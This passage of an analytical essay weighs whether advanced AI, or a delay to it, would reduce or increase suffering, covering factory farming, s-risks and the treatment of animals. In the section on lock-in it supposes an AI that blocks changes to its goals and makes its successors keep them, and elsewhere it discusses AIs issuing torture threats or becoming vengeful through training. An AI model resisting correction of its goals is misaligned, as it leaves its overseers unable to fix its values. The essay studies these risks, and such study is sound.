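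### Could factory farming survive transformative AI?

Michael Dickens, who writes about AI and animal welfare, rejects the premise of most of these estimates. Replying to McKay, he argues that it makes no sense to imagine AI surpassing nearly all humans while regulators, lobbies and shoppers behave as they do now. If cheap copies of such a system could do almost any job, unemployment would approach 100 percent and the present political order would probably collapse. He also expects superintelligence to follow soon afterwards, which would make a ban in Florida matter very little. He concludes that either AI progress slows or the future becomes too strange to include factory farming.

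McKay accepts that most of her analysis fails if superintelligence comes quickly. She defends it for a world in which institutions and tastes are "sticky", for instance because people insist that humans make the final decisions. Dickens rightly answers that predicting no change is still a prediction. The recent pace of AI progress also makes a long period of merely human-level AI harder to count on. Even so, *Incumbents Might Be Replaced During AI Takeoff, Including in Animal Agriculture* points out that farming uses little intellectual labour, so AI might affect farms only with a later boom in robots and factories.

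A more cautious position is that farmed animals will probably lose their economic use, as oxen did when tractors arrived, but that law or sentiment could preserve them. The US government already buys surplus farm products, and a similar rule could keep farms profitable after people stopped wanting the meat. A commenter on *AI probably won’t make factory farms obsolete* gives a similar example from American ports, which must pay some dock workers to do nothing because machines took over their jobs. Such rules might last a very long time if AI systems enforced them faithfully.

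Harris (2025), in *Animal advocates should respond to transformative AI maybe arriving soon*, says that better products might displace factory farming, or farming might become "even more efficient and widespread". He adds that people might find new uses for farmed animals, such as in medicine or waste management, that better meat substitutes would not affect. He does not expect much farming in space, because he thinks most future people will be digital and won't need to eat.

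The disagreement is about who makes the decisions after the transformation and what they want. Dickens gives good reasons to think today's obstacles would disappear, but lifting a ban on cultivated meat does not make anyone prefer it. If humans keep control and still like meat from animals, a superintelligence serving them could supply it in enormous quantities. Demand might vanish if few biological humans remain, which some people who work on AI safety expect even when things go well. Dickens also thinks a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill all life on Earth. That would end factory farming too, but it would not count as relief on most suffering-focused views, and the estimates below are conditional on humanity surviving.

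Even if the farms were certain to close, that would not be enough to settle the case for earlier AI. Dickens himself supports a pause, partly because he finds it too hard to predict whether advanced AI would be good for animals overall.

### Low, middle and negative estimates

For farmed land animals, the relief share can be written as:

relief share = p × s − (1 − p) × g

Here p is the chance that substitutes displace most animal farming, s is the fraction of suffering that would then end, and g is the proportional increase in suffering if they do not. In all three estimates, s is 75 percent because some farmed animals would remain. The middle estimate uses 44 percent for p, halfway between 32 and 56, and 10 percent for g, which gives an expected reduction in suffering of 27 percent. The low estimate uses McKay's 11 percent for p and 5 percent for g, which gives 4 percent. Keeping p at 11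 percent but raising g to 30 percent, to allow for cheaper meat and higher incomes, gives −18 percent, an expected increase in suffering.

The middle estimate for serious illness is that AI would end 30 percent of the suffering. This assumes that it would end a fifth of the suffering among the two thirds of patients who lack existing remedies, and half among the rest. The low estimate uses 2 and 10 percent instead. The share could be negative if new drugs kept very sick people alive for longer without controlling their pain. The figures for poverty and for fish and shrimp are rougher judgements. All the estimates are rounded to the nearest five percentage points. They cover everything advanced AI might do, so the contribution of any tools that would still be available during a delay must be subtracted.

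| Source of suffering | Negative | Low | Middle | What could make it negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmed land animals | −20% | 5% | 25% | Cheaper meat, richer consumers, denser farms |
| Farmed fish and shrimp | −30% | 0% | 10% | Higher output per acre, while substitutes struggle on cost |
| Serious illness | −5% | 5% | 30% | Longer survival without pain relief |
| Extreme poverty | −10% | 5% | 25% | Lost work, with the gains going elsewhere |
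| Wild animals | No estimate | No estimate | No estimate | AI could help them or preserve the conditions that harm them |

Each year of delay adds about 1 trillion hours of disabling pain among broilers under the middle estimate for land animals, but prevents 800 billion hours under the negative estimate. Someone who gives even odds to Dickens's view that the farms could not survive, and otherwise accepts the middle estimate, would expect earlier AI to end more than 60 percent of this pain, or about 2.5 trillion hours a year.

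## How badly chosen values could cause suffering on an astronomical scale

Advanced AI could also create far more suffering than it ended. This would require that enormous numbers of beings capable of suffering exist, that whoever had power over them had a reason to make them suffer or no reason to spare them, and that nobody else could stop it.

jonleighton and david-veldran (2026), in *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance*, sort the dangers by who is in charge. People might misuse AI that they control, or AI outside human control might pursue goals that nobody intended. They think a further case gets too little attention, in which AI outside human control faithfully pursues its makers' values but those values neglect suffering. In every one of these cases, the suffering could be a by-product of some other aim.

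### Minds built as tools

A powerful AI might divide its work among billions of smaller programs. Sotala and Gloor call such programs "suffering subroutines" if they can suffer. They would amount to an s-risk only if they were complex enough to have experiences, if unpleasant experiences were an efficient way to make them work well, and if the values of the AI in charge gave too little weight to preventing their suffering.

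It is far from certain that suffering would be an efficient way to get work done. Pain guides animals' behaviour, but engineers need not design minds the way evolution did. The philosopher David Pearce has suggested that minds could run on "gradients of bliss", moving between more and less pleasant states without ever suffering. The Center on Long-Term Risk accepts that if such minds are very easy to design, suffering of this kind is unlikely.

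Sotala and Gloor give a reason to expect something worse. According to the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson, fear and disgust prompt specific reactions, such as escape, while joy prompts play and exploration, which build up skills and other resources over time. An AI that wanted obedient workers might have little use for workers that build up their own resources, so it might create workers that feel fear but not joy. But Fredrickson's theory is about humans, and nobody knows whether it would apply to software.

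Competition could lead even well-meaning builders to the same result. If anxious digital workers were more productive than contented ones, companies that insisted on contented ones would lose business. The economist Robin Hanson expects digital copies of human brains to spend most of their time working and still be happy on the whole. Sotala and Gloor reply that this depends on happiness and productivity going together.

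Impatience is another possible cause. Bostrom has suggested that 10¹⁴ potential lives are lost for each second of delay in settling space. A superintelligence that wanted to create as much happiness as possible, and took this figure literally, would count an hour spent designing painless robots as a loss of 3.6 × 10¹⁷ potential lives. It might therefore build robots that suffer, even though it would prefer to avoid suffering, all else being equal.

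### Simulations with sentient beings in them

Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, imagines a superintelligence simulating evolution on many planets to predict what kinds of aliens it might meet. Most of the simulated animals would die soon after birth, and painfully if they were sentient. Sotala and Gloor add that an AI might create simulated humans to study their psychology and delete them afterwards.

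A simulation would cause suffering only if it were detailed enough to produce real experiences. Anyone running simulations to make predictions has reason to leave out detail that doesn't improve the predictions, so many useful simulations might contain no minds. The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that detailed simulations could give more accurate forecasts, and that removing the suffering could make them less faithful. This is plausible for some purposes, but it does not show that anyone would run such simulations in astronomical numbers.

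People might also create sentient characters for entertainment. A player of today's computer games may kill thousands of opponents in a single game. If a billion people each killed a thousand sentient opponents, they would cause a trillion deaths, about ten times the number of land animals that people kill for food in a year. Even that would fall far short of an s-risk, which would require much more computing power than Earth is likely to hold.

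### Could digital minds suffer at all?

According to the newsletter *The Vatican, AI Legal Personhood, and Claude’s Constitution*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness is a property of living systems rather than of computation. If he is right, suffering subroutines and sentient simulations are impossible, and the remaining s-risks would need living victims, such as animals that settlers took to other planets. This suffering would grow much more slowly than digital suffering, because, as Tomasik notes, making a planet habitable would probably take thousands of years.

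The philosopher David Chalmers argues for the opposite view. He imagines surgeons replacing a person's neurons one by one with chips that do exactly the same job, so the person's behaviour never changes. If the experience of red turned into green along the way, the surgeons could make it flip between the two colours by switching a few chips on and off, and the person wouldn't notice. Chalmers finds this implausible and concludes that the finished silicon brain would have the same experiences as the original.

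His argument covers only systems that work like a brain in fine detail, so it does not settle whether a very different program could suffer. A critic can also deny that any chip could do everything a living neuron does. The guide *Digital Minds* describes the "centrist" position of the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who takes seriously both the risk that users wrongly believe their AI friends are conscious and the possibility that a very alien consciousness could emerge in AI. A system's statements about its feelings are poor evidence either way, since developers train language models on human descriptions of feelings. Because of this uncertainty, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger has called for a moratorium on research that risks creating artificial suffering.

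Doubt about digital consciousness should lower estimates of future suffering, but perhaps not by much. If there is a 10 percent chance that digital minds can suffer, an estimate of 10¹⁶ sufferers around one star becomes an expected 10¹⁵. But the same doubt applies to nearly all the dangers involving digital minds, so listing many of them does not offset it.

### Threats, conflict and cruelty

An AI could also cause suffering deliberately. Suppose one AI threatens to torture simulated people unless a rival gives up territory. The threat works only if the rival cares about those people, so an AI built to reduce suffering could attract such threats. The torture would happen only if the rival refused and the first AI carried out its threat, which it might do to protect its reputation.

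Very intelligent agents would have good reason to avoid this, since a peaceful bargain would leave both better off. The Center on Long-Term Risk replies that rational people and states also have reason to avoid war but sometimes fight anyway. Each side may misjudge the other's strength, for example, or doubt that the other will keep an agreement. The danger also requires at least two agents powerful enough to threaten each other. If one AI gained control of everything early on, it would have no rival on Earth.

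Training might make AI systems vengeful even if nobody intended it. An agent known to take revenge can deter others from attacking it, so training in a competitive setting could reward vengefulness. Deliberate harm could also result from a near miss, in which an AI has nearly the right goals but a small error leads it to cause suffering.

Some people would cause suffering deliberately if they could. Sadism tends to occur with psychopathy, narcissism and a talent for manipulation, so people who enjoy cruelty may be unusually good at gaining power. Dictators today eventually die, and while they rule they depend on soldiers and officials who might refuse an order. AI could replace the soldiers and officials and go on enforcing a dictator's rules after his death. A desire for revenge is much more common than sadism, and Sotala and Gloor warn that future societies might keep criminals alive indefinitely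 to punish them.

An AI might also give every living person a planet or a galaxy, with no rules about what happens there. If eight billion people each received one star system, and one in a million used it for torture, there would be 8,000 systems used for torture, each with room for up to 10²⁵ minds. One enforceable ban on torture would prevent this, and almost everyone would support it, so this disaster would happen only if the designers left out a very obvious safeguard.

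### How indifference could become permanent

*The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* argues that aligning AI with society's present values "would not amount to genuine moral alignment". Those values permit factory farming. If they don't change, people could spread farms, wildlife or digital workers across many planets without wishing harm to anyone.

Until now, people have been able to correct such mistakes. Slavery was once legal in much of the world, but reformers and rebels fought it, and new generations grew up with different beliefs. Lock-in would remove this possibility. Suppose a very powerful AI has the goal of satisfying human preferences and gives no weight to chickens. If someone proposes adding chickens to the goal, the AI predicts that it would then spend resources on them, which would be a waste under its present goal. It therefore has a reason to prevent the change and to make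 sure that its copies and successors keep the old goal. People might otherwise have come to care about chickens within a century, but their indifference when they built the AI could last as long as the AI does.

The values might not even be those of the people alive at the time. In Victorian London, some people opposed anaesthetics in childbirth because they thought the drugs might cause improper dreams. Sotala and Gloor use this example to show how an AI that learned its values from the historical record could give too much weight to beliefs that people have since abandoned.

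Indifference could also become permanent without an AI protecting its own goals. In *The Animal Gap in AI Governance*, Stewart describes a small group of people who use AI to seize power and don't care enough about animals to protect them. He also describes a future in which automation leaves animal campaigners with no money or time, while the industries that use animals buy very persuasive advertising. Space settlement could make reform even harder, because reformers would struggle to influence societies many light years away. Settlers who took care to avoid causing suffering might expand more slowly than others and end up with less territory.

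One objection is that future people will probably be more compassionate. They will be richer, and the Center on Long-Term Risk cites a historical trend towards concern for more kinds of beings. If sparing digital workers from suffering required almost no sacrifice, mild compassion would be enough. Tomasik doubts that greater knowledge or intelligence would make people more compassionate, since many intelligent people know how farmed animals suffer and still eat meat. Industrial farming also spread while concern for animals was growing.

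Carl Shulman, who writes about the long-term future, similarly argues that if civilisations devote some of their resources to producing as much pleasure as possible, even a slight preference for pleasure over pain could make the future happy on balance. This may reassure classical utilitarians, but it is much less reassuring to people who think that happiness cannot make up for severe suffering.

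### How language models treat animals

Tests of current language models give some evidence about the values AI picks up from people. *Speciesism in AI* (Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on 1,003 remarks that treat animals as things to use, such as praise for a pigskin jacket. The models classified 86 percent of the remarks as speciesist (discriminating by species), but only 34 percent as morally wrong. They labelled remarks about fur as wrong much more often than remarks about meat. Every remark in the set was speciesist, so a model that applied the label to everything would have scored 100 percent on recognising speciesism. The low share classified as wrong is more informative, though most people would also see nothing wrong with liking a leather jacket.

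Jotautaitė and colleagues also asked some models whom to save. The models nearly always chose one human over 100 dogs or pigs, a stronger preference than adults or children had shown. But they showed no preference between a human and a chimpanzee of equal mental ability. They may therefore give more weight to intelligence than to species, which would be bad for simple minds that can suffer.

Models may act differently from how they answer questions. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as booking agents, choosing activities for customers who did not mention animal welfare. Each model made 156 choices across 13 scenarios, with prices, ratings and order varied. Choosing at random would have avoided harm to animals 65 percent of the time. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, avoided it 64.7 percent of the time, and the worst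 two 19 percent. The low scores partly reflect the design, because the harmful activity was always the closest match to the customer's request. Human travel agents might do no better, but nobody has tested them on the same scenarios.

*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) put nine models in charge of simulated tractors. When an animal stood in the way, the model could drive over it without losing any fuel or swerve, which usually used 2 units from a tank of about 200. When the instructions listed morality among the scoring criteria, the share of animals killed ranged from 0.4 percent to 98.8 percent, depending on the model. When the instructions didn't list morality, every model killed at least 84 percent. The models almost never hit rocks, which would have lost them 10 units of fuel, so they understood the controls.

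Instructions made a large difference in both tests. When the travel agents worked for a company that said it cared about animals, their rate of harmless choices rose by 48 percentage points on average. This suggests that the systems can take animals into account but often don't unless someone asks them to, and a business that profits from harming animals has little reason to ask. The effect can also be fragile. Adding four lines about how the tractor worked raised one model's killing rate from 4 to 39 percent, even though the instruction about morality remained.

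Training can change these tendencies more directly. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports that a model trained on documents about animal welfare scored 55.7 percent on questions about the treatment of animals, compared with 44.8 percent for one trained on documents about urban density. Later training may undo this improvement. *Helpfulness Hurts* (Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) reports that further training to be helpful reduced a similar compassion-trained model's score from 60.2 to 35.7 percent, while training on computer code left it at 65.2 percent, not a significant change. The comparison used only 30 questions and a small model, and larger models might behave differently.

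The least familiar beings may fare worst. In the travel test, models tended to avoid an activity more often when a larger share of public discussion about it concerned animal welfare. They chose a harmless option 83 percent of the time when the alternative was swimming with captive dolphins in Hawaii, but only 1 percent of the time when it was a marine park in Orlando. The test had 13 scenarios, so this is only suggestive, but if the pattern is real, models would neglect digital minds that nobody has campaigned for yet. On *MORU*, a test about aliens, digital minds and vulnerable humans, models scored between 67.6 and 84.4 percent overall, but caution towards unfamiliar beings was among their weakest areas.

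The tests don't show what a superintelligence would value, because a model whose behaviour changes with a few lines of text does not have locked-in values. They are better evidence of what developers would lock in if they made the result of today's training methods permanent without giving special thought to animals.

### Suffering in nature that nobody relieves

Advanced AI might give people the power to relieve wild animals' suffering, but they might never use it. People could already do more with vaccines and contraceptives. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that future civilisations might be indifferent to this suffering, prefer to leave nature alone, or fear making things worse. Better forecasting would reduce that fear, but it would not persuade someone who values wilderness for its own sake to intervene.

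The same could happen on other planets, if sentient animals live there. Pearce imagines "cosmic rescue missions" to help them. Tomasik thinks such missions are less likely than projects that spread Earth's wildlife, because nobody has found alien life and some people already want to seed other planets. Settling space to relieve suffering would also give people the means to cause much more of it.

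### How likely, and on what scale?

Published opinions differ widely on how likely s-risks are. Sotala and Gloor consider them about as probable as human extinction, while the Center on Long-Term Risk thinks the worst ones are much less likely. Sotala said in the Future of Life Institute's *Astronomical Future Suffering and Superintelligence with Kaj Sotala* that some of his colleagues thought extreme suffering might be more probable than extinction, though this depended on many assumptions. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an s-risk, since Sotala and Gloor also include futures in which only a small fraction of a huge population suffers.

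Tomasik gives about a 70 percent probability that, if humans or their descendants settle space, they will cause more suffering than they prevent. He reached this figure by considering ways settlement might reduce suffering and finding, for most of them, a way it might add at least as much. The figure is a personal judgement and ignores any happiness created. Someone who agreed with him but thought settlement only 50 percent likely would put the overall chance of this outcome at 35 percent.

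He expects suffering to increase mainly because of the energy available. Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's output. Computers that captured a thousandth of that output would have about two million times as much energy as reaches Earth. Even if they produced only a thousandth as much suffering per unit of energy as life on Earth does, the total would be about 2,000 times greater than on Earth.

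A sceptic can reply that a disaster on this scale needs several specific things to go wrong. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance of vast digital populations, a 30 percent chance that they could suffer, a 30 percent chance that suffering would be useful to whoever ran them, and a 50 percent chance that nobody would prevent it. If each figure assumes the previous conditions hold, the overall chance is:

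0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.0225, or about 2 percent

These numbers are only illustrative, and halving all four would reduce the result to 0.14 percent. They also cover only suffering that is useful to someone, so threats, cruelty and the spread of wildlife would add to the total. The sceptic is right that most mistakes in an AI's goals would not make it want suffering, but an AI could still cause suffering as a by-product if it had a use for it and did not care enough to avoid it.

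## Whether delay would make the values better or worse

S-risks are a reason for delay only if delay makes them less likely or less severe. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance of an s-risk if advanced AI arrives in 2030. If the chance would still be 2 percent in 2040, waiting ten years would do nothing to reduce future suffering, however terrible the s-risk might be. If the chance would fall to 1.5 percent, delay would help, and if it would rise to 2.5 percent, delay would do harm. People who argue for delay often describe an appalling future and conclude that we should wait, without saying what would change during the wait or who would change it.

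### Time for wisdom to catch up

Tomasik argues for slower progress in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* (2013). He imagines people in the Middle Ages developing technology so fast that they come close to building general AI. Their beliefs and institutions would also have improved quickly, but not enough to make up for the centuries of experience they missed. They would have made worse decisions about AI because their philosophical understanding, political structures and social norms were less developed. Tomasik also compares societies to crystals, which have fewer defects when they grow slowly. He argues that people who have longer to adapt to one level of technology can fix more problems before they reach the next.

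The analogy is only suggestive, but races between developers offer a more concrete mechanism. A team in a race has to build something that can win, even if the result falls well short of what the team wants. If checking an AI's subprograms for signs of suffering takes six months and a rival is three months behind, a team that runs the check loses the race, though it might gladly have run it with no rival. This is why Tomasik expects AIs built in a hurry to lack safeguards against sentient simulations and suffering subroutines. More time would also let groups with different values bargain. A minority that cared intensely about digital minds could offer its support on another issue in return for the check.

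Slowing technology might also slow the growth of wisdom. Tomasik therefore asks whether society would be wiser on reaching a given level of technology if it got there more slowly. Suppose AI arrives when technology has doubled, which takes about 18 years at 4 percent annual growth and 35 years at 2 percent. If society gains one unit of wisdom a year on the fast path, it will have gained 18 units when AI arrives. On the slow path, it would need to gain just over half a unit a year to match that.

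Nobody can measure wisdom in units, but the example suggests that delaying AI alone is better than slowing the whole economy. Moral and political change probably depends more on peace, trade and education than on AI research. Tomasik quotes Carl Shulman's observation that rising incomes go together with stable democracy, peace and more liberal values. If a delay caused a long slump, people might become less generous.

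The medieval example also spans about five hundred years, while most proposals for delay involve ten or fewer. If moral understanding improved at a constant rate, a ten-year delay would bring a fiftieth of the improvement in that example. Ten years might still be enough to develop a particular safeguard, though that is a more modest claim than saying humanity will become wise.

Greater wisdom does not always help those who want to reduce suffering. Tomasik gives the example of shelters that would let humanity recover from a near-extinction. He probably opposes them because they make space settlement more likely without making humane values more likely. If ten people work for the shelters and one works against them, supporters outnumber opponents by nine. If better education multiplies both groups by a hundred, the difference grows to 900, although the proportions stay the same. A more thoughtful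 society might likewise become better at settling space without caring more about suffering.

Tomasik does not seem to think that these arguments make a general case against technology. In a table of his beliefs on his site Reducing Suffering, he gives a 50 percent probability that faster technological innovation increases net suffering in the far future, and a 47 percent probability that faster economic growth does. He calls most of the numbers "quick intuitive guesses". They are compatible with wanting particular technologies to arrive later, such as computer hardware and artificial consciousness, which his essay says are probably bad to accelerate.

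### Has concern for outsiders grown?

Delay looks better if people tend to care about more kinds of beings as time passes. Tomasik describes understanding, institutions and social norms as improving almost steadily through history. Lukas Gloor is more guarded in *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems* (last updated in 2021). He accepts that there is a case for a general trend towards improvement, for example in violence, but says it does not hold for the number of animals people harm for food.

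Factory farming is a serious counterexample to moral progress because it grew in societies that were improving in other ways. Medieval farmers may have cared less about animals than people do now, but they couldn't keep billions of chickens in sheds. Since then, people's power to harm animals has grown much faster than their willingness to protect them. The number of animals in cages therefore suggests moral decline, even if attitudes have improved. The number of victims is a better guide to s-risks than attitudes are, because advanced AI would increase human power again, and by far more.

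Factory farming may be a temporary exception. Tomasik gives a 60 percent probability that most people will regard it as a great evil of the past by 2100, if biological humans still exist. But 2100 is 74 years away, so delaying AI from 2030 to 2040 would leave time for only a small part of that change. People may also condemn the farms only after cheap substitutes have replaced them, when condemning them requires no sacrifice. That would give little reason to expect them to protect digital minds whose labour was still useful. Tomasik gives only a 15 percent probability that wild-animal suffering will be a mainstream moral issue by 2100, which suggests that he expects concern to spread slowly to victims whom nobody is deliberately harming.

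The decline of war is weaker evidence than it looks. Gloor notes that a few enormous disasters may account for most deaths from violence, disease and famine. If so, we can learn little about the underlying danger from decades without such a disaster. If a world war had a 1 percent chance of starting each year, the chance of getting through 80 years without one would still be 45 percent.

Values can also get worse. Tomasik believes that humanity is plausibly on a good path for the next few decades, but he says a new Cold War between the United States and China could spoil it. He also worries about religious ideas of eternal torture becoming more popular among powerful people, and he notices vengeful impulses among modern liberals too. A long delay would leave more time for a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. Gloor thinks a civilisation rebuilt after such a catastrophe would more likely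 than not face greater s-risks than the present one, though he is not very confident of this. If the chance of such a catastrophe were 0.2 percent a year, it would be about 2 percent over a ten-year delay and nearly 10 percent over fifty years.

Any improvement also has to last until it can influence the AI. In the written discussion *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025), the philosopher Andreas Mogensen thought it natural to worry that efforts to improve values would lose their effect over time unless some event locked them in. Fellow philosopher William MacAskill replied that he considers lock-in this century quite a bit more likely than extinction, and that choices made now could affect what gets locked in. The values that matter for a decision about delay are therefore those of the people in charge when lock-in happens. A delay during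 which people became more compassionate would do little good if a war reversed that change before then.

### When progress in alignment makes things worse

Extra time would let researchers do more work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend. This is usually a benefit if the main worry is extinction, but it could also increase suffering. Partial success could turn an AI with random goals into one whose goals are almost right, and some near misses would cause more suffering than a complete failure.

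An AI with random goals might create sentient workers or simulations, but only where they served those goals. An AI with almost the right goals might create vast numbers of minds because people value them, so a small mistake about what makes a mind happy could cause enormous suffering. In an essay about near misses on the website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik imagines people asking an AI to fill space with happy creatures. The AI's idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so the creatures it makes suffer from severe depression or anxiety.

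In Tomasik's most extreme case, an AI contains a perfect description of human values, but a sign error reverses its goal, so it makes the world as bad as possible by human standards. He calls this a toy example and hopes it is unrealistic, since engineers could add many checks. But similar mistakes happen in ordinary life. In 2016, a Hillary Clinton campaign aide meant to call a fraudulent email "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate", which helped hackers get into the campaign chairman's account, whereas a gibberish reply would have done no harm.

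The danger of a near miss is greatest somewhere between no alignment research and perfect alignment. With no research there would be almost no danger, because nobody would be aiming at human values, and with perfect alignment there would be none. Nobody knows which side of the peak the field is on now, so nobody knows whether more research would increase the danger or reduce it.

These invented numbers show how an AI's goals could affect a decision about delay. An AI with random goals causes one unit of suffering, one whose goals narrowly miss the intended ones causes ten, and one with the intended goals causes 0.2 rather than zero, because its makers' values are imperfect.

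| State of alignment research | Random goals | Near miss | Intended goals | Expected suffering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 90% | 2% | 8% | 1.12 |
| Partly successful | 50% | 20% | 30% | 2.56 |
| Very successful | 10% | 5% | 85% | 0.77 |

A delay that took researchers only from the first row to the second would more than double expected suffering, while a longer one that took them to the third row would reduce it by about a third. These results depend mostly on how bad the average near miss is. If it caused only as much suffering as random goals, expected suffering would fall at each step, from 0.94 to 0.76 to 0.32. On these probabilities, partial progress would be harmful only if the average near miss were at least about twice as bad as random goals.

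An AI with nearly human values may not cause more suffering than one with random goals. Gloor thinks most near misses would probably cause about as much. Tomasik adds that an AI with roughly human values might at least avoid torture, whereas one with random goals would have no reason to. An AI that misunderstood sentience might also create far fewer sentient beings than people would have wanted. But Tomasik has no firm opinion, because he thinks even a very small chance of something like the sign error could make near misses the most dangerous group overall.

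Tomasik also points out that concern for suffering could backfire. Suppose the future would by default contain a millionth of the suffering that is physically possible. An AI that opposed suffering could remove at most that millionth, while an AI with the reversed goal would create all the rest. On this simple calculation, writing concern for suffering into an AI's goals does more harm than good if the chance of a reversal exceeds one in a million. He does not conclude that people should stop caring about suffering, since those who care about it are also most likely to study such problems. He is less sure that anybody should try to write that concern explicitly into an AI.

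A more ordinary near miss could happen without any technical error, if people gave an AI a definition of suffering that left out, say, digital minds as simple as insects. An AI with random goals would ignore such minds too, but Gloor thinks an AI with human values is more likely to create them, for instance as characters in games or animals in simulated landscapes. An AI with human values is also easier to threaten.

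Gloor still favours careful development without races. He expects alignment research to be roughly neutral or slightly positive for suffering-focused views when researchers give little attention to the worst outcomes, and strongly positive when they give them a lot. He particularly likes work on corrigible systems, which let people correct their mistakes, and thinks early AIs should not try to represent human values in full. The Center on Long-Term Risk prefers targeted research for a similar reason. Broad interventions change many things about the future at once, some for the worse, while research aimed at near misses or at destructive conflict between AIs is less likely to have such side effects. A delay is a very broad intervention, so its effect on s-risks depends heavily on what researchers do with the time.

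Gloor also doubts that people would reflect carefully when it matters most. He criticises the idea that preventing extinction leaves wiser descendants free to decide whether to settle space. He argues that if wise and modest people control the future, most of the bad outcomes will already have been avoided, and that the larger danger is passing a point of no return before such people are in control. Delaying AI has a similar limit, because more time helps most with developers who would use it well. A delay that didn't change the other developers would leave much of the risk in place.

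### More rivals, and less careful ones

A pause lets developers who are behind catch up with the leaders by studying published research and building data centres and power stations. If five developers then restart on roughly equal terms, their AIs form ten pairs of rivals that might threaten one another, whereas a single clear leader's AI would have had no equal to fight. Gloor suspects that worlds with several competing AIs may also be especially likely to contain sentient subprograms. An AI with clever rivals has to keep predicting their behaviour and react under time pressure, which may require the kinds of processing that produce sentience.

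Supporters of a global moratorium answer that a pause that lets others catch up is not really a pause. They want a moratorium that would make research on superintelligence as unacceptable as eugenics is now, and that the great powers would enforce against everyone else. This is a good answer about research but a less convincing one about computer chips, which companies want for many other purposes. Following Bostrom, Tomasik warns that a surplus of hardware could make progress more abrupt once someone finds the missing ideas, and could bring advanced AI within reach of more groups, including extreme ones. A moratorium that ignored chips might therefore end in the kind of race it was meant to prevent.

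Tomasik says a one-sided pause would also give cautious people less chance of shaping the result, because those pursuing rapid breakthroughs would carry on while everyone else stopped to think. He considers a slowdown in the United States but not in China, which at the time of writing he thought had a more authoritarian government and cared less about animal welfare. He guesses that the harm from this would be very small compared with the benefit of slower technology worldwide, partly because he thinks China could reach American levels of humane concern within a few decades, and partly because less American military research would put less pressure on other countries. His guess assumes that an American slowdown would slow the whole world, and little of the benefit would remain if other countries took over the lead.

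Bostrom thinks badly implemented pauses could do more harm than good. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development*, a summary of his paper, lists some of the ways this could happen: development could go underground or move into the military, governments could cheat on agreements, and regulators could put on a show of control without reducing danger. Military projects are especially worrying from a suffering-focused view, because the designers would want systems that win conflicts and would have little reason to ask whether parts of those systems suffer. Tomasik argues that a cold war would slow economic growth but speed up research on technology with military uses, so slower growth does not guarantee slower AI.

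Critics disagree about whether a pause would help safety research. Some expect alignment research to stagnate without new systems to study, so that plausible but false theories become accepted. That would favour a late pause of the kind Bostrom recommends, but a late pause is also harder to maintain, because advanced AI is closer and more people know how to build it.

Enforcing a delay could also be dangerous. In *AI pause will likely backfire*, Nora Belrose opposes even a workable global moratorium because she fears that a world government strong enough to enforce it would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny. Such a tyranny would be a form of lock-in that could happen without superintelligence. The risk depends on how the moratorium is enforced. Inspecting a few very large data centres requires much less power over people's lives than checking every computer. But as chips and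 algorithms improve, smaller installations become capable of dangerous work, so a moratorium that lasts for decades would probably need increasingly intrusive inspection.

Matthew Barnett adds, in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, that a temporary pause could become permanent. He observes that as AI capabilities improved, calls for strict regulation went from almost unheard of to common among people worried about AI, and he sees no obvious point at which the demands would stop. A permanent pause would be a disaster for someone who values a great future above everything, but a mixed result on many suffering-focused views, since it would prevent s-risks from superintelligence but also rule out any relief that only advanced AI could bring.

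### Human-controlled and uncontrolled futures

Vinding doubts that human control of AI is clearly safer than the alternative. He also finds it highly uncertain whether any realistic pause would be beneficial overall, on almost any impartial view and not just a suffering-focused one, and he thinks most advocates of a pause are quite overconfident. He does not oppose campaigning for a pause, and thinks a reasonable person could support it. But he considers the danger of horrific outcomes under human control about as urgent as the danger of horrific outcomes under AI control.

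Tomasik gives a 52 percent probability that human-controlled AI would lead to less suffering than uncontrolled AI. That is close to even, but it doesn't measure how much the amounts of suffering would differ. Someone could accept this estimate and still think that human control would prevent a great deal of suffering if it turned out better and add only a little if it turned out worse.

In *My beliefs, updated*, Stafforini puts the chance that human-controlled AI would lead to less expected suffering than uncontrolled AI at only 5 percent. His question is slightly different, since he asks what he would believe after thinking about the problem for another ten years. Someone could reach such a low figure by expecting humans to fill space with far more sentient beings than an uncontrolled AI would, so that total suffering would be higher even if most of those beings were happy. The gap between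 5 and 52 percent on nearly the same question suggests that neither figure deserves much weight.

Uncontrolled AI might cause suffering for the slightest benefit to its goals. Gloor expects a superintelligence with compassionate goals to accept small losses to avoid causing suffering, perhaps by running fewer or less detailed simulations or using slightly less efficient robots. Human control makes such an AI possible, but people could also choose indifferent or cruel goals. Tomasik thinks basic human instincts protect against the very worst changes in values, since it is hard to imagine most people wanting to create as much suffering as possible. An AI without human common sense would lack this protection.

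Animals are the hardest case for the view that human control is enough. During the EA Forum's *AGI & Animals Debate Week* in March 2026, participants discussed whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) would go well for animals if it went well for humans. Simon Eckerström Liedholm, a biologist at the research group Wild Animal Initiative, put the probability at about 30 percent, thinking particularly of wild animals. In *My position statement*, a suffering-focused ethicist half agreed but set a higher bar for what counts as going well for humans, arguing that the adoption of farming brought some people unprecedented wealth and power at the expense of very many others. These answers show that people who work on animal issues are far from sure that a good outcome for humans would also be good for animals. However, neither answer compares human control with uncontrolled AI, which could treat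 animals even worse.

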